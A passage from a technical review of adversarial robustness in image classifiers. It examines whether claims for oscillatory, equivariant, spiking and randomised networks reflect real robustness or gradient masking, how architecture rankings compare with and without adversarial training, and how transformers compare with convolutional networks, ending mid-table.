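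The front end therefore defeats the gradient attacks, and the random choice defeats Square Attack. The highest figures came from classifiers that had already undergone adversarial training at a small radius, 2/255:

| Network | Clean | After gradient attacks | After Square Attack as well | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier with front end | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random ensemble of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

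These figures come from 500 test pictures, with 99% confidence intervals of ±2.5 points on the 90.8% and ±3.6 points on the 18.2%. In their simple adaptive attack, Boytsov and colleagues computed adversarial examples for the classifiers without their front ends, then gave those pictures to the complete system. This worked because the front end changes so little.

Several of the warning signs were present. For the single network, Square Attack reduced accuracy far more than the gradient attacks did. As the radius grew, accuracy fell much more slowly than it does for adversarially trained networks without a front end, and it did not reach zero even at ε = 1, where the attacker can replace the whole picture. Adversarially trained ResNets without a front end showed the normal pattern, in which attacks using the true gradient are stronger than those estimating it from scores. A ResNet-18 kept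 42% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 53% under a version that estimated the gradient from scores alone.

AutoAttack has a separate "rand" version for randomised networks, which uses only two gradient attacks with EoT. This version can overestimate the robustness of a network that is random and also masks its gradients, because it has no gradient-free attack. Boytsov and colleagues had to add one, Square Attack, back for the test above. Randomness alone does not always defeat AutoAttack. Among random ensembles of three different architectures without front ends, the least robust kept 29% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 30% that individual members averaged under PGD.

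### Oscillatory networks

The most prominent recent claims of high robustness without adversarial training concern networks of coupled oscillators. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, based their design, AKOrN, on the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to describe how oscillators such as flashing fireflies fall into step. In its original form, each oscillator i has an angle θᵢ that changes at the rate

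dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is oscillator i's own speed. A positive Jᵢⱼ pulls oscillators i and j towards the same angle, and a negative one pushes them towards opposite angles.

AKOrN replaces each angle with a vector xᵢ of length 1 in N dimensions. With N = 2 the vector is a point on a circle, as in the original model. At each step the network computes

Δxᵢ = Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj( cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ )

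and then replaces xᵢ with xᵢ + γΔxᵢ, rescaled to length 1. The learned matrix Ωᵢ rotates the oscillator, cᵢ carries information from the picture, and the learned weights Jᵢⱼ connect it to other oscillators. Proj removes the part of the update that points along xᵢ itself, leaving only the part that turns it. After a few steps, a readout measures how the oscillators line up with one another and passes the result to the next block. The networks in the robustness experiments had three blocks. The convolutional version took three steps in each block, and the version with an attention block took six, four and two.

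The intuition is that if an attacker disturbs some of the oscillators, their neighbours can pull them back into alignment, but no one has proved that this limits the effect of an attack. Miyato and colleagues prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, the updates never increase a quantity they call the energy. Their trained networks don't satisfy those conditions, and even if they did, this would not by itself keep two nearby pictures in the same class.

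On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack gave these results, with EoT for the oscillatory networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.41% | 0.00% |
| Repeated convolutions, no oscillators | 93.46% | 0.00% |
| AKOrN, convolutional, N = 2 | 88.91% | 58.91% |
| AKOrN, with an attention block, N = 2 | 91.23% | 51.56% |
| AKOrN, with an attention block, N = 4 | 93.51% | 0.00% |

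Miyato and colleagues call AKOrN "robust by design, even when trained on only clean examples". The network in the second row is a useful control because it also applies the same layers repeatedly. Its result shows that repetition alone is not enough to stop the attack.

Other results are harder to interpret. Removing Proj lowered robust accuracy from 64.9% to 0.1% and raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.9%. The size of this effect is surprising because the oscillators stay on the sphere either way, and Miyato and colleagues describe the operation as changing only the length of the update. They also observed that with N = 2 the oscillators fluctuate noisily between steps. A network with noisy internal states may have learned to tolerate disturbances, or it may give attackers noisy gradients.

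Miyato and colleagues tested whether noise tolerance could account for the result by comparing AKOrN with ResNets trained on images with added Gaussian noise. At similar clean accuracy, the best of these ResNets reached 25.5% robust accuracy, against 64.9% for AKOrN. Ordinary noise training therefore doesn't explain AKOrN's score, but the comparison doesn't test whether AKOrN's gradients are informative. There is some evidence that they are. At a much larger radius of 64/255, attacks on AKOrN produced changes that Miyato and colleagues found interpretable, which would be unlikely if the gradients were pure noise.

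#### Adding predictive pretraining

The September 2026 successor, Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), adds a pretraining stage. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, an AKOrN network first trains without labels using X-PhiNet, a method in which it learns to predict its internal representation of one altered version of an image from its representation of another. It then learns to classify images with ordinary cross-entropy loss. Neither stage uses adversarial examples.

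To separate the architecture from the pretraining, the experiment tested all four combinations on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the "rand" version of AutoAttack with 20 draws per gradient:

| Architecture | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.31% | 0.17% |
| AKOrN | 64.98% | 76.63% |

(The running text of the OPL paper attaches the 0.31% to the pretrained ResNet-50, but its table of results gives 0.17% for that network.)

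Pretraining added 11.65 points to AKOrN and nothing to the ResNet, so whatever stops the attack depends on the oscillators. The comparison is well designed to locate the source of the effect, but it cannot show whether the effect is robustness or gradient masking, because all four cells use the same attack. The results would look the same if the oscillators obstructed gradients and pretraining made the obstruction worse.

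The 76.63% would be remarkable if it were close to the true value. The OPL paper cites two adversarially trained networks for comparison, which reached 73.71% and 75.28% under standard AutoAttack. Training the first took about 358 times as much computation.

Raising the oscillator dimension N from 2 to 4, with the other main settings unchanged, reduced robust accuracy from 76.63% to 0.03% and raised clean accuracy from 86.81% to 92.06%. In the main sweep over settings, every network with N = 4 had a robust accuracy of 4.01% or less. The OPL paper conjectures that two-dimensional oscillators are so tightly coupled that individual features can't shift in the direction an attacker wants, and that two extra dimensions allow this. Masking could also explain the drop. Miyato and colleagues saw noisy oscillators at N = 2, so the change to N = 4 may have made the gradients usable and the network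 easy to attack. The accuracies alone are compatible with both explanations.

The results also vary a good deal for such a specific mechanism. The standard deviation was only 0.76 points over five training runs of the main configuration, but in a wider sweep, two runs with identical listed settings had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. The run with the lower robust accuracy had the higher clean accuracy, 89.61% against 87.91%.

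#### Do the diagnostics rule out masking?

The OPL paper checks for gradient masking in several ways, including giving PGD more steps. Robust accuracy fell from 79.80% at 10 steps to 77.90% at 20, 76.51% at 50 and 76.10% at 100. This steady decline is consistent with informative gradients, as the paper says, but masked networks can show it too. The stabilised neural ODE, whose apparent robustness came largely from the solver, fell from 71.20% to 63.20% as PGD went from 20 steps to 1,000.

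The second check, Square Attack, left accuracy at 81.81%, higher than the 76.63% under the gradient attacks, as expected if the gradients work. However, OPL starts its oscillators in random states, and Square Attack works poorly against randomised networks. One of Boytsov and colleagues' random ensembles, made of vision transformers with masking front ends, kept 81% accuracy under Square Attack but only about 1% under BPDA. That ensemble chooses at random among three networks, which may disturb the scores more than a random starting state does. Even so, a high score under Square Attack is weak evidence of robustness for any randomised network.

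The third check went against OPL. Adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 left it with 70.59% accuracy, six points below the white-box figure. A white-box attack should have lowered accuracy more, because it uses OPL's weights, while these examples were made without them on a network with a quite different architecture. Transferred examples were also stronger under an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, where they left 78.52% accuracy and 100-step PGD on OPL itself left 82.11%. The OPL paper treats Square Attack outperforming the gradient attacks as a classic sign of masking, and the transfer results can be read the same way. The paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks might reduce accuracy further.

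The attacks already tried show that OPL's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%. The limit is probably lower, since a picture counts as broken if either attack succeeds. The white-box attack changed the network's answer from right to wrong on about 10.2% of all test pictures, and the transfer attack did so on about 16.2%. The share that survives both attacks is therefore between about 60.4%, if the attacks broke entirely different pictures, and 70.6%, if the transfer attack broke every picture that the white-box attack did. The lower number is approximate because the white-box figure is an average over five trained networks. Even 70.59% is below both adversarially trained networks in the comparison.

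AKOrN without pretraining is less accurate under the white-box attack (64.98%) than under the transfer attack (67.05%), as is normal. When each network is scored by the lower of its two results, the benefit of pretraining shrinks from 11.65 points to at most 5.61. Pretraining probably produced some of the apparent gain by making the white-box attack less effective.

None of this proves that oscillatory networks lack robustness. A ResNet-50 is a fairly poor substitute for an oscillatory network, so the transfer attack may be far from the strongest available. An AKOrN network with N = 4, or one without Proj, is a better substitute because it has nearly the same structure as the robust version and gives attackers usable gradients. If adversarial examples made on these networks also fooled the N = 2 network, that would be strong evidence of masking, and if they did not, the claim of robustness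 would be more credible.

Removing the randomness would also help, because Square Attack, which is part of standard AutoAttack, is much more dependable on a network that always gives the same scores for the same image. One OPL network with a fixed starting state had 76.81% robust accuracy, about the same as the random version, so randomness is not the main reason the gradient attacks fail. But that score comes from the same "rand" protocol, which includes no gradient-free attack.

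Until someone runs such tests, the 64.98% for AKOrN and the 70.59% for OPL are upper bounds from attacks that were not designed for oscillators. They are not good estimates of intrinsic robustness.

### Equivariant networks

In October 2025, researchers reported that convolutional networks with rotation- and scale-equivariant layers resisted FGSM and PGD attacks better than ordinary ones, without adversarial training. These layers are constrained in how they respond to rotation and changes of scale, but an attacker's small pixel changes need not resemble either.

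There is less reason to suspect gradient masking in equivariant networks than in oscillator networks, since equivariant layers are usually ordinary convolutions with shared or transformed filters. However, the tests used only FGSM and PGD, which on their own give a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. The full AutoAttack would be a straightforward next test for networks with no random parts.

The theoretical case for these networks uses CLEVER, a score that estimates how far a picture can be altered before the network changes its classification. CLEVER samples points around the picture, measures how steeply the gap between two class scores changes at each point, and uses the largest values to estimate the steepest slope in the region. It then divides the gap at the original picture by that slope. If the gap is 2 and the estimated slope is 4, the score is 0.5.

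The CLEVER score resembles the certificate for a 1-Lipschitz network, but it uses a slope estimated from a sample instead of a proven upper bound, so a high score is an estimate of robustness and does not certify any picture. If the true slope reaches 20 in a thin region that the sample missed, the slope alone guarantees a distance of only 0.1. Masking makes the problem worse, because a function that is flat almost everywhere and jumps in a few places will usually yield small sampled slopes and a large score.

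### Spiking networks

Each neuron in a spiking network accumulates input over a series of time steps and sends a spike, a 1 instead of a 0, when the total crosses a threshold. The derivative of this step function is zero on either side of the threshold and undefined at the threshold itself, so the exact gradient is useless for both attacks and training. To train the network, designers replace the derivative with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate gradient, during the backward pass.

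An attacker can use a surrogate too, which is a form of BPDA, but choosing one is difficult. A narrow surrogate is close to the true step but passes almost no signal from neurons far from their thresholds, while a wide one passes more signal but may give a gradient that points in the wrong direction. The surrogate that worked best in training may not be the best for an attack, so an evaluation that reuses it may overstate robustness. Many time steps can also make gradients vanish or explode, and some spiking networks convert pixel values into random spikes, so the attack must also average over that randomness.

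Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether spiking networks are more robust than conventional ones. The surrogate gradient used in the attack may explain some of the disagreement. If accuracy under attack changes substantially with the surrogate's width while the network's weights stay fixed, the higher figures come from weaker attacks, and only the lowest is a usable upper bound on robust accuracy. A fair comparison requires tuning the attack separately for each network, since the same surrogate-based PGD settings can be strong against one spiking network and weak against another.

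## Do architectures rank the same with and without adversarial training?

High intrinsic robustness would be more useful if adversarial training built on it, which requires R(a, t₀) and R(a, t₁) to rank architectures similarly. Two public datasets come closest to a controlled test because they cover the same 6,466 small architectures. Jung and colleagues attacked the networks after standard training, while Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained all of them. On CIFAR-10, PGD accuracy after standard training is a poor predictor of PGD accuracy after adversarial training, and accuracy on unaltered images is a much better one.

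### The two datasets

Both datasets use NAS-Bench-201, a set of architectures for testing architecture search methods. Its networks share one skeleton and differ only in the cell, a small block that the skeleton repeats. Each cell has four nodes connected by six edges. Each edge carries one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, a skip connection, or "zero", which deletes the edge. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 ways to fill the edges, which produce 6,466 distinct architectures.

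| | Jung and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Standard, 200 epochs | 7-step PGD at 8/255, 50 epochs |
| Networks per architecture and dataset | 1 | 3 |
| PGD test | 40 steps, towards the least likely class | 20 steps |
| Other attacks | FGSM, 100-step APGD, Square Attack | FGSM, AutoAttack |
| Main test radii | 0.1/255 to 8/255 | 3/255 and 8/255 |

Training for both groups of networks used only random crops and flips as data augmentation. Wu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet, using about 58,000 training runs and 107,000 GPU hours.

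### What the correlations mean

Wu and colleagues compared the two datasets using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an architecture's two ranks and n is the number of architectures. Rearranging this gives a root-mean-square difference in rank of about n√((1 − ρ)/6), so each correlation corresponds to a typical number of places. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

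| Measure after standard training | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training | Typical shift in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.970 | 457 places |
| FGSM accuracy | 0.937 | 663 places |
| PGD accuracy | 0.382 | 2,075 places |
| (Random order) | 0 | 2,640 places |

Under PGD, the correlation between R(a, t₀) and R(a, t₁) is 0.382, only modestly better than a random ordering of the architectures. Ordinary accuracy is a far better guide than R(a, t₀) for choosing an architecture for adversarial training. But even a correlation of 0.970 leaves a typical shift of 457 places, so ordinary accuracy can identify good architectures but not the best ten.

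The published correlations also allow a rough check of whether intrinsic robustness helps predict trained robustness once clean accuracy is known. With clean-accuracy rank held fixed, the partial correlation with trained robustness is about 0.30 for PGD accuracy and 0.66 for FGSM accuracy. FGSM accuracy therefore adds a good deal of predictive information, but that information may not be about robustness. The best architectures have nearly equal clean accuracy, and FGSM accuracy may separate them better.

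### How much of this is a floor effect?

The 0.382 correlation could be low because adversarial training reorders the architectures, or because PGD accuracy at 8/255 is a bad measure of their robustness after standard training. There is good evidence for the second explanation. Even without adversarial training, the networks' PGD accuracy correlates at only 0.322 with their clean accuracy and at 0.487 with their FGSM accuracy at the same radius.

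A floor effect, the loss of information when nearly all networks score close to zero, would produce this pattern. Jung and colleagues report the 8/255 results only as a distribution plot, but accuracy is already low at 1/255. They looked for the architectures with the highest clean accuracy using local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a cell and keeps the improvements. The architectures it found averaged 18.74% accuracy under APGD at 1/255. Accuracy at 8/255 should be lower still, which leaves little difference between architectures to rank.

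Over ten standard training runs, Valentim and colleagues' NERO-Net architecture averaged 0.13% accuracy under 20-step PGD on the pictures it had classified correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. Architectures whose scores differ by about that much could easily swap places from one run to the next, and Jung and colleagues had only one trained network per architecture and dataset. Rank correlation gives these swaps as much weight as swaps between networks 20 points apart.

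When accuracy under attack is close to zero, inaccurate networks can outrank accurate ones. A network that gives the same answer to every CIFAR-10 picture is right 10% of the time, whatever the attacker does, while an accurate network may score zero. Valentim and colleagues had a similar problem in their evolutionary search, where networks that nearly always predicted one class looked robust on the pictures they got right, so they rejected any candidate that predicted the same class for more than 90% of pictures.

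Rankings after standard training also change between datasets. Jung and colleagues found that FGSM rankings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the small ImageNet were positively correlated, but that correlations for stronger attacks were close to zero or negative. After adversarial training, however, Wu and colleagues found high correlations across the three datasets. If an architecture's PGD rank after standard training changes with the dataset, there is little reason to expect it to stay the same under a different training method.

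Differences between the two PGD attacks probably also matter. The attack that Jung and colleagues describe pushes each picture towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which is harder than causing any mistake. On the architectures with the highest clean accuracy, accuracy was 41.17% under this attack at 1/255, but 18.74% under APGD. The attack therefore failed to find many adversarial examples, and may have missed more on some architectures than on others. The difference in training length is less of a concern, because the two datasets' clean-accuracy rankings still correlate at 0.977.

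Even so, the floor cannot explain everything, because scores at 1/255 still vary widely between architectures. Local search guided by FGSM accuracy found architectures that averaged 69.10% under FGSM, close to the maximum of 69.24%, but only 23.18% under APGD, where the best score in the search space was 54.02%. The architectures that best withstand the stronger attack are not the ones with the best clean or FGSM accuracy, the two measures that predict trained robustness well. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because a single gradient attack may have failed on the architecture that scored 54.02%. The true rank correlation is probably above 0.382 but well below 0.970.

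### Weak architectures and the top of the ranking

NAS-Bench-201 includes many cells that barely compute anything, and these raise every correlation because they do badly under any kind of training and are easy to separate from good ones. Wu and colleagues grouped the adversarially trained networks by the number of deleted edges. The best network with no deleted edges had 79.5% clean accuracy and 48.3% under PGD at 8/255, while the best with four of the six edges deleted had 53.2% and 31.9%.

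The rankings agree less near the top. Among adversarially trained networks, Wu and colleagues found that the clean and robust rankings matched well for weak architectures and diverged for strong ones. They also compared the ten best architectures after standard training with the ten best after adversarial training, ranked by average accuracy under FGSM and PGD at 3/255 and 8/255. The two lists contained noticeably different cells. After adversarial training, the best cells used 3×3 convolutions on most edges and a skip connection directly from input to output. The highest average accuracy was about 60% after adversarial training and about 30% after standard training.

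However, differences in rank near the top may not matter much in practice, because many are between architectures that are almost equally robust. Wu and colleagues ran local search on the adversarially trained networks, looking up 150 architectures per run. When guided by clean accuracy, the search found networks with a mean PGD accuracy of 47.8% at 8/255. When guided by PGD accuracy, it reached 48.1%, and the architecture with the best average robustness in the whole space has 48.2%.

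Both datasets are public, so two better tests could be run without training any new networks. The first would correlate APGD accuracy at 1/255 after standard training with AutoAttack accuracy after adversarial training, using only the strongest few hundred architectures. The second would look up how robust the ten most intrinsically robust cells are after adversarial training.

### Why the rankings could differ

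The theorems on two-layer ReLU networks give one reason to expect different rankings, since standard training can miss robust weights that an architecture has available. A theorem by Wu and colleagues gives another reason for extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The architecture of such a network affects the result through its neural tangent kernel, k(x, x′). The kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output for pictures x and x′, both taken with respect to the weights at their starting values.

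The values of k for all pairs of N training pictures form a matrix K. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that does not depend on the architecture, the theorem bounds the expected error by a multiple of

L · √(yᵀK⁻¹y / N)

where L is the number of layers and y is the list of labels. The pictures that go into K depend on both the training method and the test:

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
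|---|---|---|
| Error on clean pictures | Clean pictures | Pictures attacked once |
| Error on attacked pictures | Pictures attacked once | Pictures attacked twice |

When a picture is attacked twice, the second attack starts where the first ended, so the result can lie outside the original ε-ball. An architecture may have a favourable matrix for pictures attacked once and a worse one for pictures attacked twice. The theorem therefore does not imply that R(a, t₀) and R(a, t₁) rank architectures the same way.

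In the table, robust error after standard training and clean error after adversarial training depend on the same matrix, so architectures should rank similarly on both. In the NAS-Bench-201 data, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.898 when robustness is measured with FGSM and 0.313 with PGD. The PGD correlation is lower than expected, possibly because of the floor effect. Neither correlation confirms or refutes the theorem, which gives only upper bounds on error and applies to much wider networks than those in NAS-Bench-201.

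### Looking for robustness in the architecture alone

Devaguptapu and colleagues concluded that a network's topology can provide robustness without adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 show how strongly such a conclusion depends on the attack:

| Network | Design | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | By hand | 93.48% | 52.43% | 24.27% |
| DenseNet-169 | By hand | 94.74% | 53.53% | 26.21% |
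| DARTS | Automated search | 97.03% | 58.53% | 7.09% |
| NSGA-Net | Automated search | 96.94% | 66.08% | 11.10% |

NSGA-Net is the most robust of the four under FGSM, but both hand-designed networks beat it under PGD. The ranking by intrinsic robustness can therefore depend on the attack, even without adversarial training. The PGD figures are also doubtful, because Miyato and colleagues measured 0.00% for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at the same radius. Most of the 24.27% of inputs counted as robust may have adversarial examples that PGD failed to find in ten steps.

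In a better-controlled experiment, Devaguptapu and colleagues picked cells at random from the DARTS search space and trained them with the DARTS recipe. Over four tries, these random networks averaged 14.47% under PGD, twice the score of the DARTS network, though with a standard deviation of 4.70 points. Their clean accuracy was about 1.5 points lower. Searching for clean accuracy therefore seems to have produced a cell with lower measured robustness than a random one. In NAS-Bench-201, by contrast, high clean accuracy went with high robustness after adversarial training. An architecture search that seems to lower R(a, t₀) could therefore still be a good choice for R(a, t₁).

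In the March 2026 search that produced NERO-Net, Valentim and colleagues scored each candidate by its clean accuracy C and its FGSM accuracy A on correctly classified pictures:

F = 17 / (16/C + 1/A)

This is a weighted harmonic mean in which clean accuracy has 16 times the weight of FGSM accuracy, so the search rewarded robustness only mildly. The winner had C = 87.49% and A = 33.25%, for a score of 0.798.

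The comparison with NSGA-Net depends on the threat model once it includes stronger attacks on the adversarially trained networks. As shares of all test pictures, the results were:

| Threat model | Training | Attack | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Standard | FGSM | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Adversarial | AutoAttack | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Standard | 20-step PGD | 0.3% | 8.1% |
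| ℓ2, 0.5 | Adversarial | The two APGD attacks | 51.6% | 59.7% |

Under the ℓ∞ threat model, NERO-Net leads NSGA-Net by 7 points without adversarial training but trails it by 6 points with adversarial training. Under ℓ2, NERO-Net leads in both settings, although all the adversarial training used ℓ∞ attacks. The reversal under ℓ∞ may be partly due to size, because NERO-Net has 26.7 million parameters and NSGA-Net has 3.4 million. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needs more data, longer training or different settings, which is plausible but untested. They leave open whether the best architecture under standard training is also the best under adversarial training.

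Architecture searches for networks that are robust after adversarial training also have a mixed record. AdvRush favours architectures whose loss surface is smooth around unperturbed images. On NAS-Bench-201, the networks it chose had 33.0% accuracy under PGD attack after adversarial training, while random search with 150 look-ups reached 47.1%. A possible explanation is Jung and colleagues' finding that two measures of local smoothness predicted robustness well for small perturbations but not for larger ones.

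AdvRush did better in a larger search space. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) used TRADES to retrain several networks of about 33 to 37 million parameters. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, AdvRush reached 52.90% accuracy, the hand-designed WideResNet-28-10 reached 51.66%, and RobNet reached 47.48%. RobNet came from the adversarially trained supernet of Guo and colleagues, so including adversarial training in the search did not ensure a better result than a standard design.

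### Changing the architecture under fixed adversarial training

If intrinsic robustness is an unreliable guide, a designer can vary the architecture and measure R(a, t₁) directly. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, did this with WideResNet-34-10, a residual network with three stages of five blocks each, all ten times the basic width. They tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 blocks in each stage and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD.

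Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under 20-step PGD varied by about 6 points. Some were more accurate than networks with more than 80 million. The five best all had only one or three blocks in the last stage, and the original design ranked 45th. Deleting the last stage lowered accuracy by 2 points compared with the original, so that stage needs some capacity.

Narrowing the last stage, by changing the width factors from 10-10-10 to 10-10-4, worked about as well as shortening it. The resulting network of 17 million parameters reached 54.99%. Scaled versions of this design reached 50.90% with 1 million parameters and only 55.35% with 68 million.

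Huang, Wang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between capacity and sensitivity. For a fully connected network with random Gaussian weights, they prove that the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

Πⱼ (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ

where hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ is the standard deviation of its weights. Wider layers raise the bound, and extra layers raise it whenever their factor exceeds 1. But such products are often loose, wider layers usually start with smaller weights, and trained weights are not random, so the theorem is weak support by itself. Their measurements are more informative. They divided the change in output under a PGD attack by the size of the perturbation, and found that narrowing the last stage lowered this ratio for the whole network. Narrowing the first stage did not. They conjecture that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output.

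The gains are smaller under AutoAttack. The comparison below uses two networks of nearly equal size, a WideResNet-34-12 with 66 million parameters and a version with a narrower last stage and 68 million parameters. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower last stage, with PGD training | 49.18% | 50.03% | 0.85 points |
| Narrower last stage, with TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | 1.63 points |
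| TRADES in place of PGD training, original network | 49.18% | 51.83% | 2.65 points |
| Best checkpoint in place of the last one, original network with PGD training | 46.06% | 49.18% | 3.12 points |
| Training with 500,000 extra pictures in place of TRADES, original network | 51.83% | 60.96% | 9.13 points |

Choosing when to stop training made more difference than reshaping the network. Someone comparing two papers could therefore easily mistake an effect of the checkpoint for an effect of the architecture. The reshaped network also has as many parameters as the original but, according to Huang, Lu and colleagues, needs about twice as many operations per picture (19.1 billion, up from 9.6 billion). Part of its small advantage may come from the extra computation.

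#### Block design

Huang, Lu and colleagues controlled for computation in their own study, which covered more than 1,200 adversarially trained residual networks. They began with the usual basic block, two 3×3 convolutions with a skip connection around them, and then changed it step by step. For their largest network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD rose as follows:

| Block | Parameters | PGD accuracy |
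|---|---|---|
| Basic | 267 million | 56.78% |
| Bottleneck (narrows the channels before the main convolution) | 265 million | 57.49% |
| Bottleneck with parallel convolutions | 265 million | 57.50% |
| The same, with convolutions also feeding into one another | 262 million | 59.48% |
| The same, with a modified squeeze-and-excitation unit | 270 million | 60.48% |

The total gain is 3.7 points with almost no change in size, and more than half of it comes from letting the parallel convolutions feed into one another. Squeeze-and-excitation computes a weight for each channel and multiplies the channel by it. The standard unit improves ordinary networks but lowered robust accuracy here. Huang, Lu and colleagues suspected that it was suppressing or amplifying some channels too strongly, and when they added a skip connection around it, it raised robust accuracy instead. The benefit of smoother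 activation functions over ReLU depended on the training settings.

They also looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between depth and width. Deeper, narrower networks were more robust until the ratio of total blocks to summed width factors reached about 7 to 3, after which robustness fell quickly. Using this ratio improved the usual designs by about 2 points. A network of 147 million parameters that combined the ratio with the new blocks reached 56.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.80% for a WideResNet-70-16 of 267 million. Both used TRADES and about the same amount of computation. Among the standard WideResNets, going from 36.5 to 267 million parameters had added only 1.1 points.

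#### Components on ImageNet

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, carried out a similar study on ImageNet, training more than 150 models. They kept the size close to the 26 million parameters of a ResNet-50 and usually changed one component at a time. These are some of the results under 10-step PGD at 4/255:

| Change to ResNet-50 | PGD accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.43% | – |
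| 7×7 convolutions in the blocks | 34.67% | +4.24 points |
| 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks per stage, instead of 3, 4, 6 and 3 | 33.33% | +2.90 points |
| Later downsampling | 33.08% | +2.65 points |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 32.64% | +2.21 points |
| Convolutions split into two groups | 32.09% | +1.66 points |
| Dilated convolutions, which skip every other pixel | 28.38% | −2.05 points |

The result for the short last stage matches both CIFAR-10 studies, which makes it one of the better-supported findings about architecture and trained robustness. The usual form of squeeze-and-excitation, however, helped here but hurt on CIFAR-10. The cause of this disagreement is unclear because the datasets, blocks and adversarial training methods all differed.

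The gains from individual architectural changes do not simply add up. Three changes to the width settings improved PGD accuracy by 0.83, 1.66 and 1.61 points when made separately, but by only 0.61 points when combined. Of the 20 modifications that Peng and colleagues list, 17 shifted clean and robust accuracy in the same direction. This fits the NAS-Bench-201 results, in which the two accuracies correlated at 0.985 after adversarial training.

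Peng and colleagues combined their best choices into a network called RobArch-S, which scored 9.18 points higher than a ResNet-50 under AutoAttack. They trained the final networks with full multi-step adversarial training, but tested components with a fast version that used one-step attacks and 15 epochs. Under the fast version, networks whose first convolution used 3×3 or 5×5 filters instead of 7×7 overfitted to FGSM and had no robustness to PGD. This result would rank those filters last, although the one-step training may have caused the failure rather than the filters.

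## Transformers against convolutional networks

The networks in the last few comparisons were convolutional, so each unit responded to a small neighbourhood of the layer below. A vision transformer (ViT) divides the image into patches, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector called a token. Self-attention layers then update each token using information from all the others. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the design does not guarantee robustness, and any claim that transformers are more robust has to be based on measurements.

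In 2021, Shao and colleagues found transformers harder to attack than convolutional networks and suggested that convolutions weaken adversarial robustness. Also in 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transformers pretrained on enough data were more robust to corrupted and unusual images. This is robustness to distribution shift, which involves no attacker.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that the transformers and convolutional networks being compared differed in much more than attention. A typical study compared a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, with a ViT-B, with about 86 million. The models also differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation, and any of these differences, including size, could have produced the transformers' lead.

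### A comparison at equal size

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs. ResNet-50 then had 76.9% clean accuracy and DeiT-S had 76.8%.

The rest of the training still differed. The ResNet's recipe used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and no strong augmentation. The DeiT-S recipe used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and three kinds of strong augmentation. RandAugment distorts pictures at random, MixUp blends two pictures and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another.

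After standard training, DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 17.8% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. At 4/255, the usual radius for ImageNet, both networks scored 0%, so results at that radius can't show any difference in intrinsic robustness.

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on one-step PGD attacks at 4/255. The transformer led until they replaced the ResNet's ReLU units with GELU, the activation function that DeiT-S already used:

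| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | 5-step PGD | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 38.70% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 44.01% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 43.95% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

Swapping the activation function added 9.1 points under AutoAttack and erased the transformer's lead. Bai and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks can be as robust as transformers if they adopt the transformers' training recipes. Describing the swap as part of a training recipe is misleading, because the activation function is as much a part of the architecture as attention is. In R(a, t₁), the swap changed a but not t₁.

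The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a network can match DeiT-S under this attack without attention. It does not show that architecture is unimportant, since one architectural change added nine points.

### Trading recipes

Bai and colleagues also tried each family's recipe on the other. These are the results under 100-step PGD:

| Network | Convolutional recipe | Transformer recipe |
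|---|---|---|
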